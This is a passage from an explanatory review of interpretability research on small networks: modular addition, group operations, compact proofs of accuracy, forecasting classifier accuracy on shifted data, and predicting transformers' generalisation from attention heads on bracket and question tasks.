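The pizza method fails for 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

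Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one with its attention fixed, so that it could not vary how much it drew on each part of its input. Both answered every pair correctly. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91 per cent. The ordinary transformer reached 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. Two networks with identical answers can therefore have different weak points, and an inspector who knows a network's method knows where to look for them.

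The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, but the clock formula explained 75 per cent. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. Many networks used neither method, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had arranged the numbers in circles.

Later work disputes the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency instead of examining neurons one by one. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that both designs carry out the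 same algorithm, and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single underlying algorithm.

The shared disc is good evidence that the two networks begin the same way, but by itself it doesn't explain why only one of them failed on nearly opposite numbers when it had a single circle. The two sides may partly be describing different stages of the computation.

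### Rival accounts of combining shuffles

A similar dispute concerns mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle g into a matrix ρ(g) and multiplies the matrices, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The score for a possible answer c is the trace, or the sum of the diagonal entries, of

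ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). For five cards, two kinds of matrix explained 85 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not increase the loss.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) examined the same kind of network and described a process of elimination. One neuron might respond to whether the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 3, as 24 of the 120 shuffles do. If it doesn't, the neuron can raise the scores of the other 96 shuffles. Many such neurons together single out one answer. Each set of 24 shuffles is an example of a coset.

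Both teams supported their accounts with interventions as well as observations. Stander and colleagues warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations. But neither team had a test that a partly correct explanation would fail.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed testing an explanation of a network by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for that network. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a huge number of steps, and someone who understands the mechanism should be able to skip most of them. The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low minimum.

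One study examined 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The network first gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies whatever it attends to. Even when the input is a 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets about 53 per cent of the attention, since 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 0.53.

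The first shortcut relies on attention producing a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. A still shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with rounded counts.

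| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention rule | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structure were right. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter.

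A proof's length has to be judged together with the tightness of its bound, because a trivial proof can show that accuracy is at least 0 per cent, and running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without explaining how it works. A good explanation lets a short proof guarantee high accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found that the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks whose attention was closer to depending only on the size of the input numbers.

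The guarantee is useful for generalisation because it covers every input in the stated range, including those not in the training data. It does not cover inputs outside that range, such as the number 64 or a list of five numbers. Someone also has to define the correct answer for every input in advance, which is easy for "largest number" and much harder for "harmful request".

### Testing the accounts of shuffling

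Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to the dispute over shuffles. They first found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. For five cards, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges the vectors exactly as the shuffle rearranges the cards.

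Each neuron measures where a shuffle sends one of these vectors. Its value therefore comes from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is the same for every shuffle that sends a given card to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed. The new account also explains a puzzling earlier result, that networks learn one of the two kinds of four-dimensional matrix much more often than the other. The more common kind needs only five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

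They then trained 100 networks on the five-card task and turned the explanations into proofs of minimum accuracy. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed a minimum of only 0 per cent for every network. Those based on the new account guaranteed 50 per cent on average and took about a third as long as running every input (0.75 seconds against 2.20). The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. Inspection showed that many of the networks for which the proof failed lacked part of the structure the explanation requires. For the 55 networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 92 per cent.

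They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions could have ruled out a wrong explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence that an explanation was correct. Interchange interventions have the same problem when several simple models pass the same test.

This only partly settles the dispute. The two earlier accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons, and neither is complete. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They also point out that a guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, since turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and their choices may have been too pessimistic. More recently, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*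 (2026) examines theoretically whether training leads networks to the basic matrices of any finite group.

### What stands in the way of larger models

Noise is the main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning about a network. In the largest-number task, the attention rule comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a very simple one. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple matrix and add little error. When they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't combine this way, but there may be no short explanation of why. A deeper network has more steps at which the problem can arise.

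Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea. It now seeks an estimate of accuracy rather than a guarantee, and derives that estimate from the network's structure instead of from running examples. *AlgZoo* (2026) is its collection of test cases, with networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers).

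One family of small networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC used only a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest when one position is left out. From this they built a somewhat larger network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to their own design, or estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as by running it on random lists.

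## Forecasting image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data from how they organise classes

Ordinary photo classifiers have millions of parameters, so nobody can explain their answers as completely as researchers did for networks that add numbers. A less ambitious approach is to measure one property of many classifiers on familiar photos and check whether it predicts their accuracy on shifted photos. This explains little about any single classifier, but it directly tests whether the way models organise classes is related to how they generalise.

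### Measuring how bad a mistake is

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, forecast a classifier's accuracy on shifted data from the kind of mistakes it makes on ordinary data. Mistaking a cat for a dog is less serious than mistaking it for a car, because cats and dogs are closer in a hierarchy such as WordNet. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. The LCA distance between the right answer y and a wrong answer y′ is

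D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(LCA(y, y′))

I is the information content of a node, −log₂ p, where p is the share of all classes at or below that node. The distance works out as the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes under the common ancestor. Take an invented hierarchy of eight classes: two birds (ostrich and crane), two big cats (lion and jaguar) and four vehicles. For a photo of an ostrich, the distances are:

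| Wrong answer | Lowest common ancestor | Classes under it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Bird | 2 | 1 |
| Lion | Animal | 4 | 2 |
| Bus | Everything | 8 | 3 |

A classifier's score is the average distance over its mistakes, and a lower score predicts better accuracy on shifted data. Suppose one classifier gets 80 of 100 photos right, and its mistakes are 5 at distance 1, 5 at distance 2 and 10 at distance 3. Its score is (5 + 10 + 30)/20 = 2.25. Another gets 60 right, with 30 mistakes at distance 1 and 10 at distance 2, so its score is (30 + 20)/40 = 1.25. The second classifier is therefore predicted to do better on shifted data, even though it is less accurate on these photos. Unlike abstraction match, this score depends on the correct answer.

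The forecast is based on the idea that a classifier's mistakes reveal which features it relies on. If it recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks, it will sometimes confuse them with flamingos or cranes. If it relies on the grass in the background, it will confuse them with lions. A drawing of an ostrich also has the legs and neck but may not include grass, so a classifier that relies on legs and necks is more likely to recognise it.

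Shi and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which four classes form two pairs. One feature follows the pairs, and another separates the classes more clearly but ignores the pairs. A classifier that used the second feature made fewer mistakes on ordinary data than one that used the first (14 per cent against 33), but its LCA distance was twice as large. When the second feature was missing from the test data, the classifier that relied on it did no better than chance, while the other's error rate barely changed, at 32 per cent. The example clarifies the hypothesis but doesn't support it, because Shi and colleagues chose which feature to remove. If they had removed the first feature, the classifier with the better LCA distance would have failed instead.

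### A comparison of 75 models

Shi and colleagues studied 75 existing image models. Of these, 36 were trained on the class labels of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes based on WordNet. The other 39 were trained on captioned images, and all but two came from the CLIP and OpenCLIP collections. The researchers measured each model's LCA distance on ordinary ImageNet photos and its accuracy on five shifted datasets with ImageNet classes. These datasets contain new photos similar to ImageNet's (ImageNet-v2), sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), photos that an earlier classifier got wrong (ImageNet-A), and objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet).

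For example, ResNet50, which learned from labels, got 73 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photos right but only 36 per cent of the renditions. A CLIP model got 58 per cent of the ordinary photos right and 56 per cent of the renditions. Its average LCA distance was 6.33, compared with 6.54 for ResNet50. The typical common ancestor therefore covered about 80 classes for CLIP and 93 for ResNet50, so even the CLIP model made many serious mistakes.

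The table shows how strongly each measure on ordinary photos correlated with accuracy on the shifted data, ignoring the sign of the correlation.

| Shifted data | All models: accuracy | All models: LCA | Label-trained: accuracy | Label-trained: LCA | Caption-trained: accuracy | Caption-trained: LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sketches | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
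| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Across all the models, LCA distance predicted accuracy on the four harder datasets much better than accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos did. But this advantage almost disappeared within the label-trained and caption-trained families. The two measures correlated at 0.99 among the label-trained models and 0.97 among the caption-trained models, so they carried nearly the same information. The clearest exception was ImageNet-A, where LCA distance predicted accuracy somewhat better among the caption-trained models.

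Most of the overall result therefore comes from the difference between the two families. The label-trained models learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from other images, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the label-trained models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos. LCA distance corrects for this, which is useful to someone choosing between a CLIP model and a ResNet. But the caption-trained models also saw more varied data, and any score that ranked them ahead would have correlated with accuracy on the harder datasets. The correlations within families suggest that a simple forecast using ordinary accuracy and the model's family would do about as well as LCA distance.

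Shi and colleagues also compared LCA distance with methods based on either a model's average confidence on the shifted photos or how often pairs of models agree on them. Across all 75 models, LCA distance gave the smallest average error on sketches, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and about the same error as average confidence on ImageNet-R. Among the caption-trained models, average confidence was better on sketches and ImageNet-R. LCA distance is practical because it can be measured without running the model on shifted photos, but forecasting accuracy from it requires a line fitted to other models whose accuracy on the shifted data is already known.

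### Why many different hierarchies work

Many datasets have no hierarchy like WordNet, so Shi and colleagues also built hierarchies from the models. They averaged a model's representations of each ImageNet class and sorted the 1,000 averages into 2 clusters, then 4, and so on up to 512. Two classes count as close if they still share a cluster when the clusters are small. They built one hierarchy from each of the 75 models and used each hierarchy to score all the models.

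All of these hierarchies worked fairly well. On the four harder datasets, the average correlation with accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.93, and the lowest for any hierarchy was 0.58. Even the best of them did slightly worse than WordNet on each of these datasets.

One explanation is that the hierarchies agree on the broad groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and that these groups account for most of the correlation. If so, people without a human-made taxonomy could still use the method. But a good score is weak evidence that a model shares the human hierarchy in particular, since a hierarchy taken from a model that generalises badly can also produce the correlation.

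The missing control is a shuffled hierarchy, like the one Brust and Denzler used. The 75 models form two families that typically confuse different classes. Even a meaningless hierarchy might happen to place the classes that one family confuses closer together, which could produce a high correlation. A convincing test would try many shuffled hierarchies and report the results within each family.

### Training towards the hierarchy

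If organising classes by kind helps generalisation, training a model to do so should raise its accuracy on shifted data. Shi and colleagues froze six image networks and retrained only the last layer. The training rewarded the right class and gave partial credit to other classes according to how close they were to it in WordNet. Shi and colleagues then averaged the new layer's weights with those of a layer trained in the usual way.

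Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos barely changed. On ImageNet-R, it rose by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points for five of the networks and by 6.0 for ResNet50. Averaging weights without the hierarchy accounts for little of the gain, except in the smallest network, where it accounts for almost half.

Partial credit could help just by making the training targets less absolute, whatever hierarchy it follows. The results for the smallest network, ResNet18, suggest that the content of the hierarchy matters too. With settings that favoured shifted data, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 0.5 points with a hierarchy from a small label-trained model, 1.8 with one from OpenCLIP and 3.2 with WordNet. But these hierarchies also spread the credit differently, so a shuffled version of WordNet would have been a cleaner comparison. The networks were frozen, so the experiment changed how the last layer uses the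 representations, not how they are arranged.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues did include wrong hierarchies. CLIP can classify a photo by comparing it with written class names, and they added each class's ancestors to its name, as in "dalmatian, which is a type of dog". This raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 39 to 43 per cent, while random ancestors lowered it to 33 per cent. However, the correct ancestors raised accuracy on ordinary photos by about as much, from 59 to 63 per cent. The ancestors may simply make the names clearer, for example by showing whether "crane" means the bird or the machine.

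### The shape of each class

LCA distance uses only a model's outputs. Other researchers forecast generalisation from the model's representations, by treating each class's photos as a cloud of points and measuring its shape. An important source of this approach is Sorscher and colleagues' 2022 theory of learning new classes from a few labelled examples. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) summarises the theory.

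The theory assumes a simple rule: average the examples of each new class and give any other photo the label of the closer average. With one example per class, this is how the invented classifiers A and B labelled the python. The theory predicts the error from the distance between the clouds, their relative sizes, the directions in which they stretch, and their dimensionality

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the cloud along its i-th axis. A cloud with equal variance along ten axes has D = 10, and one that varies almost entirely along a single axis has D close to 1. If the two clouds are equally large and neither stretches along the line between their centres, the prediction becomes

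error = H(½ d² √(Dm))

Here m is the number of examples per class, d² is the squared distance between the centres relative to the clouds' spread, and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With d² = 0.4, one example per class and D = 10, the predicted error is 26 per cent. Raising D to 40 lowers it to 10 per cent, as would keeping D at 10 and using four examples per class. More dimensions help because the ways one photo is untypical of its class are then less likely to line up with those of another photo.

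These predictions closely matched the errors of a trained ResNet50 on pairs drawn from 1,000 new object classes. But the calculation uses the clouds of the new classes, so an inspector would need photos from them. Li and colleagues also point out that the ideal cloud shape depends on the task. Clouds with few dimensions make it easier to separate many known classes, while clouds with many dimensions make it easier to learn new ones.

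### Forecasting transfer from familiar classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measure only the clouds of familiar classes. They compare their measures to blood pressure, which doctors can use to anticipate illness without fully understanding its mechanism.

Their measures give more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. The calculation draws a vector t of random normal numbers and finds, for each class, an anchor point s. This is a point in the cloud, or a mixture of its points, that helps to determine whether the classes can be separated. The anchor point is the sum of the average anchor point for that class and a deviation s₁. For round clouds with no relation to each other, the effective dimensionality D and the utility Ψ are averages over many draws of t:

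D = average of (s₁ · t / ‖s₁‖)²

Ψ = average of (s₁ · t / s · t)²

For a sphere in ten dimensions, D is 10. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when training compresses a class without making it easier to separate from other classes. If the class collapses to a single point, its utility is zero.

Together with R, the size of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, these measures give the number of dimensions needed to separate P classes:

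N = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

N is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions that leaves the classes separable at least half the time. For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11 when D is 10 and about 9 when D is 8. Reducing D therefore makes familiar classes easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues nevertheless found that lower effective dimensionality and lower utility predicted worse results on new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with varied training settings. All the networks classified between 88 and 95 per cent of ordinary test photos correctly. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet photos. Networks with similar ordinary accuracy differed widely on the new classes, and effective dimensionality and utility predicted these differences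 much better than ordinary accuracy did.

A plausible explanation is that compression discards information. A network that represents all dogs as nearly the same point has lost details, such as coat length, that a later task may need. But higher dimensionality isn't always better, since untrained networks also have high-dimensional clouds and generalise badly. The forecast applies only to networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

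The best predictor also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted photos of the original ten classes, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor, and the geometric pattern did not hold. The measures therefore forecast whether a representation contains enough information for new classes, not whether the network's existing classifications will stay accurate. They also mainly describe variation within a class, so they reveal little about which classes are subtypes of others.

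### Choosing between two sets of weights

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs for which the PyTorch software library offers an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. When one set had clearly higher dimensionality and utility, they predicted it would do better on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions. Otherwise they made no prediction.

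The measures produced predictions for 14 of the 20 designs and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37 per cent for ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches 67 correct out of the 180 comparisons for all 20 designs. On the same 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy was right about a third of the time.

The result is useful to anyone who would otherwise choose the weights with the highest ImageNet accuracy. But always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent. The measures' whole advantage over this simple rule comes from one design, a wide version of ResNet50. It was the only design for which they recommended the newer weights, and they were right on eight of its nine datasets. Eight of the other designs belong to one family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons also provide much less evidence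 than 126 independent ones would.

Comparing two sets of weights for the same design rules out differences in architecture, but not in training. The newer weights come from different training recipes, which may compress the clouds and harm transfer independently. Chou and colleagues did not change the geometry while holding the recipe fixed. Several other measures of the clouds also did well, with accuracies of 62 to 76 per cent, so the results don't show that effective dimensionality and utility in particular are the properties that matter.

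### Training models to organise images as people do

Changing how a model organises classes can provide stronger evidence than these correlations. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this by fine-tuning image models on simulated human judgements. The models improved on shifted data, but whether the new organisation caused the gains depends on the details of the training.

They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about photos of 1,854 objects. This was too narrow a set of images for training large models, so they used it to adjust a teacher, a large model called SigLIP that had learned from captioned images. For three images i, j and k, the probability that a model treats i and j as the most similar pair is

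P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

where S is the dot product of two representations. If a fox and a cat have a dot product of 2 and both have 0 with a starfish, the model picks the starfish as the odd one out with a probability of 79 per cent. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of the teacher's representations so that these probabilities matched people's choices, including how uncertain people were. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44 to 62 per cent, close to the ceiling of 67 per cent that disagreement between people allows.

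Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to label 10 million triplets of ImageNet photos. Each triplet contained two photos from one of 500 clusters and a third from another, which emphasised differences between clusters. They trained the other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the students' original weights.

Training moved photos from the same everyday category, such as dogs, closer together in the students' representations. Photos from the same broad category, such as animals, moved somewhat closer, and photos from different broad categories moved apart. The students learned this hierarchy from the clusters and the teacher's similarity judgements, without being given it as labels.

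This fits the gains on BREEDS, the benchmark that trains and tests on different subpopulations of each class. A classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others, which is easier if the model represents all dogs similarly. But BREEDS consists of ImageNet photos, and the students' training also drew on ImageNet, so the test breeds were new to the classifier that used the representations but not necessarily to the model that produced them. ImageNet-A is a better test in this respect because its photos come from outside ImageNet. Every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose, and the gains were comparable to those from methods designed for such data.

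### Structure or a better teacher

The main results compare each student before and after this training, so any gain in accuracy could come from the human-like arrangement or from other useful things the students learned from a powerful teacher. SigLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images, while some of the students had been trained only on ImageNet. Copying the similarities of an unadjusted SigLIP might therefore also have improved the students' accuracy.

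Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned model with an ablated version that relied more on superficial style. Where the two disagreed, every person in the study sided with the aligned model more often. This shows that the training made the model's judgements more human-like, but the comparison did not measure accuracy on shifted data. Researchers could separate the explanations by training the same students on the same triplets, once with the original SigLIP as teacher and once with the adjusted one, and comparing their accuracy on ImageNet-A. A further version could shuffle the broad categories while keeping the similarities within each one.

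The findings of Chou and colleagues also complicate the structural explanation. They link compressed classes to worse transfer, yet Muttenthaler and colleagues moved photos of the same category closer together in models' representations and usually improved learning from one example. Both results can be right, because the points in a class can move closer together without occupying fewer dimensions. Different tasks may also favour different arrangements. A model that only has to recognise dogs benefits from ignoring differences that it would need to tell breeds apart. Measuring effective dimensionality and utility before and after the human-similarity training would help to explain why the results differ.

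### What a forecast says about one model

A correlation across many models can be strong even when the forecast for one of them is badly wrong. For the largest vision transformer in Chou and colleagues' test, the measures predicted that the older weights would do better, but they did so on only one of the nine datasets, so the forecast would have misled someone choosing between the weights.

A forecast also assumes that the new model resembles the models used to establish the correlation. Shi and colleagues note that someone could build a classifier that always picks the wrong class closest to the right one, which would have a low LCA distance but zero accuracy. If developers start to train models for a low LCA distance, the measure could improve without the features that originally made it informative.

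Even an accurate forecast gives only a classifier's average accuracy over a dataset. Suppose two classifiers both get 40 per cent of ObjectNet right, but one fails mostly on chairs and the other on medicine bottles. The forecast would be the same for both, but only the second would be dangerous in a pharmacy. To find out which inputs will cause a failure, an inspector has to connect particular internal features to particular answers, as some researchers have tried to do for transformers that process text and symbols.

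## Predicting from its internals how a transformer treats unseen inputs

Two teams have tested whether a transformer's internal features can be used to predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. Both had some success, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about which features to rely on. One found useful predictors in parts of the network that worked against the behaviour being predicted, while the other found the most reliable predictors in variables that the network uses to reach its answers.

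### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit their training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to close. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

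counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The string `(())` satisfies both rules, and `()))` satisfies neither. The string `())(` satisfies only the counting rule, because its first three symbols contain more closing brackets than opening ones. The hierarchy in this task consists of brackets nested inside brackets, not categories within broader categories.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule was enough to label them all correctly. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. Nesting accuracy is the share of these strings that a model labels false, so it is 100 per cent for a model that follows the nesting rule and zero for one that follows the counting rule.

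The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Li and colleagues trained 15 models with each combination of these settings, using different random seeds. All the models labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the new strings. Sixty-six models always followed the counting rule. Twenty-eight had a nesting accuracy of at least 90 per cent, but only three always followed the nesting rule.

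Another 18 models used an unanticipated rule, labelling a new string true if it began with an opening bracket. This rule mislabels half of the false training strings, so the models must have done something else on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network, and many other one-layer models passed through a stage with the same accuracy on the new strings. If so, a leftover mechanism can determine a model's answers on unfamiliar inputs without visibly affecting those on familiar ones.

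The models form clusters, but only 53 per cent of them settled at a nesting accuracy of at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent. This only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model follows a rule either fully or not at all. A forecast that a model will follow the nesting rule often means only that it will lean towards it.

### Attention heads that track nesting

An attention head in a transformer sets how much information each position takes from each earlier one. Li and colleagues looked at each head's weights from the end of the string, where the model produces its answer, to the brackets. They call position j a violation if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, written o(j) < c(j).

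A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention weights on the violations from those on the other brackets. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations, so a head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 tracks them. A head with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 also tracks them, by attending more to the other brackets. A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

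Nearly all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to positions of the same kind as the last one, so they attend to violations only if the last position is a violation. The table shows how the two types would treat three invented strings.

| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
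|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar) | 3rd, 4th | 3rd, 4th | 3rd, 4th |
| `)(((` (familiar) | 1st | 1st | 2nd, 3rd, 4th |
| `())(` (new) | 3rd | 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 4th |

Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head that follows the same pattern on these strings will therefore attend to the parts that look properly nested. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended more to violations on the new ones.

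Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had only violation-detecting heads, and 8 per cent had both. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

### How well the heads forecast the rule

Of the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96 per cent had a nesting accuracy above 50 per cent on new strings. Only 68 per cent of the models above 50 per cent had such a head, so the forecast missed the other 32 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is also high partly because the nesting rule was common. Every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned it, so anyone could have predicted the outcome for those models without examining their internals.

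Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with other predictors on models they had not used to fit the forecast. They scored each forecast by AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One test held out models at random, and a harder one held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay.

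| Forecast based on | Random models held out | Whole training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On randomly chosen models, the training settings gave the best forecast, because depth and weight decay largely determine which rule a model learns. This also makes the heads look more informative than they are, because some of their apparent success comes from separating one-layer models from the rest, which can be done from the number of layers alone.

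The 30 models in the harder test have the same depth and weight decay, so the training settings can rank them only by number of heads, which made no significant difference to the rule. The drop to 0.54 was therefore almost inevitable. The heads' score of 0.73 is more informative, because it shows that even among these models, attention on familiar strings carried some information about the labels a model would give to new ones.

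The simple statistics, such as the average position a head attends to and its largest weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though none of them refers to violations. This is a problem for the idea that the forecast depends on understanding the model. But the nesting interpretation gives a reason to expect one rule over the other before anyone has tested a model on new strings. With the statistics, researchers can only learn which rule to expect from other models whose behaviour is already known.

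Lee and colleagues rate attention analysis as not predictive at all. The bracket models are a counterexample, although researchers built them for this purpose and knew both candidate rules in advance.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. A model has to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the one in the main clause.

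The new sentences have another auxiliary before the main one, as in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

The researchers searched the first three layers for heads that, just before the model writes the question, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary. A head counted only if it did this on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The published precision of 76 per cent and recall of 85 per cent imply that about 45 of these 59 models leaned towards the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head.

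So the head is informative, but as a yes-or-no forecast it is right for about 57 of the 79 models, while always guessing "hierarchical" would be right for 53. When Li and colleagues used the heads to rank held-out models, the AUC-ROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for simple attention statistics.

It is also unclear what the head detects. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The correlation with behaviour on new sentences holds either way, but familiar sentences alone can't show that the head represents sentence structure. The same problem arose with the neuron that might respond to doctors or to men.

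### Removing heads that predict the nesting rule

The obvious explanation for the bracket results is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They then remeasured nesting accuracy on the new strings.

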